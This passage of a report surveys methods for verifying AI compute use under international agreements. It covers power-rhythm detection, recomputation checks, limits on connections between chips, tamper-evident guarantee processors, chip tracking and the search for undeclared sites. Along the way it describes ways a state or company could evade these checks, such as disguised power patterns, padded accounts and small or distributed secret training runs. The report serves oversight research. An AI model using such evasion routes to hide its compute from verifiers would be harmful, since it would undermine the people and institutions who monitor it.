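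The best disguise escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute samples, but the software still caught at least 87 per cent of those runs over a full day. In small training experiments, a model using the disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to learn as much. The software detects a regular rhythm, so other jobs with a similar cycle would trigger it. The software would also be less useful at a site with declared training, where the verifier already expects that rhythm.

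### Re-running samples and limiting connections

Both ways of counting depend on the declared work being real, which the verifier can check by re-running random parts of that work on a trusted cluster. Research on this check has mostly dealt with training, but a company may use a large share of its chips to answer users' requests. Baker and colleagues would therefore extend the check to inference, by re-running a sample of those requests, and to scientific simulations, by re-running the steps between two saved states.

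For inference, the developer would have to keep users' requests for a while. According to Baker and colleagues, storing them would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. The requests may include medical records or government secrets, so the developer could delete them after a few days if the checks found nothing wrong, or large customers could store their own.

Re-running a job shows that it produced the declared results, but not that it was worth doing. A developer could pad its account with near-copies of the same work to explain hours that would otherwise look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would look for duplicates and for code that does unnecessary calculations, which they consider much harder to detect than duplicates.

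The trusted cluster can also record how a job's power use changes over time. The verifier could compare this pattern with readings from the original machines and count the matching hours as explained. Baker and colleagues say tests are still needed to determine whether someone could produce the same pattern with a shorter job.

Scher and Thiergart propose a way to rule out training without finding out exactly what the chips did. The operator would divide its machines into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the constant updates that a large training run normally needs. Inspectors could check the cables in person and by camera without seeing any code.

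In the example, this could explain most of the 190 million chip-hours spent answering users, and recomputation wouldn't affect the result. But the limits could hinder services that handle images or video. They would also become less effective if developers learned to train large models with less communication between chips.

### Counting inside tamper-resistant hardware

Hardware that recorded a chip's work directly would remove much of the guesswork. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing a signing device, which they call a "guarantee processor," in with each AI chip. The device could record the chip's work because it would have access to all the data and instructions going in and out. They call the whole system a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee.

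The processors in many cases could combine their signed records into a single statement, such as that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact total. They could also show that nobody had ever trained a model above a set limit on a particular group of chips, which is the hardest claim to support with outside measurements.

The hardware could also enforce rules, for example by blocking a chip unless its owner installed an update every three months. This would give whoever controlled the updates a great deal of power over other countries' computers. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the system could require several states to agree on any change to the rules.

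Ansari describes two other designs. The first would use the counters an H100 already has for its operations, but Nvidia built these for debugging and people can access them through the chip's internal software. The second would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip works. The blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, but no single case would protect them.

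Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 how feasible the main parts of an accounting system were and how long they would take to prepare:

| Part | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounts | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Re-running samples | Medium | 1 to 5 years |
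| Guarantee processors that monitor work | Medium | 2 to 5 years |

The estimate for compute accounts looks optimistic, because the accounts depend partly on re-running samples, which could take up to five years to prepare.

In April 2026, Ansari still classed counters inside chips as "requires R&D", meaning that the idea is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use, which would be between 2032 and 2034 if chip makers started now. Kimpson and colleagues also wrote in November 2026 that secure ways to read a chip's own counters did not yet exist.

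Researchers have made more progress on other parts of the problem. Anyone can re-run Gensyn's model exactly, and Gargiulo and Kulp can recognise training from a single chip's power use, but neither project accounts for a whole data centre. Funding has also been modest. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

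Existing chips are an obstacle too. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could instead develop a separate processor and case in one to two years and fit them to existing chips in about another year, but the engineers would need physical access to every chip.

It would be hard to make the case secure against a government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its own and AMD's comparable security features. Ansari therefore argues for hardware that reliably shows when someone has tampered with it, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. IAEA seals work this way. They show an inspector that someone has opened a container, but they don't stop anyone from opening it.

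### Finding undeclared sites

Even a perfect account of known chips would miss an undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, while there are tens of thousands of data centres. The verifier would start with the total number of chips in a register. A company can also rent chips, so the verifier would need cloud providers' records of what each customer used.

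This works best for new chips, and millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite estimates by Epoch AI that show how much outsiders know about them:

| Chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips worldwide | 20.2 million |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 million |
| In a building that Epoch AI had identified | About 3 million |

Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with access to sales records and building permits could find many more sites. But hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

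Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month. A smaller site would take longer and look more like an ordinary building.

The verifier would also need information from people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A secret project would also need people to build the site, supply its equipment and approve its spending.

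To make reporting safer, the developer would regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. Staff could also compare the declaration with what they knew of their own work. An engineer might not know about a secret run but could notice that 2,000 chips listed under their project had never been available to it.

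A government could still limit a project to a small, loyal group, which will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the engineering. Intelligence agencies could help detect such a project because they don't need the other side's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself.

A developer could also spread a secret run across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that investigators could look for the purchases, as banks look for split payments. It concludes that chip tracking, whistleblowers and financial intelligence could together defeat a determined state, though no single method would. A secret project would have to avoid all of them at once, which would be easier for a government that controlled its own banks and customs records than for a company.

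### How confident researchers are

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify each other's large-scale use of AI. They interviewed 18 experts and outlined a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. But they expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work could start sooner, though nobody knows how reliable they would be.

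Scher and Thiergart also think governments could verify many possible agreements if they had the political will, but they say it is difficult to show that known chips aren't being used for a large training run. They want any system to make cheating much harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long. In the power simulations, the best disguise needed less than four times the usual compute, well short of that target.

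Both assessments assume an opponent with a government's resources. A regulator dealing with a company in its own country would have an easier task, because it could demand records, enter buildings and question staff under oath. It might also accept less certainty, since a company has less money than a government to spend on hiding a project and is less able to keep one secret.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful about undeclared sites than about known ones. At a known site, inspectors can cut the power if they can't establish what the chips are doing. Hidden sites become harder to find as better methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs. If the limit had to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP, 160 H100s could reach it in six months. They would use roughly 160 kilowatts, about a sixtieth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect.

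Baker and colleagues agree that verification can't prevent violations indefinitely. They see it as a way to monitor the most advanced models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later become cheap enough for many others to develop.
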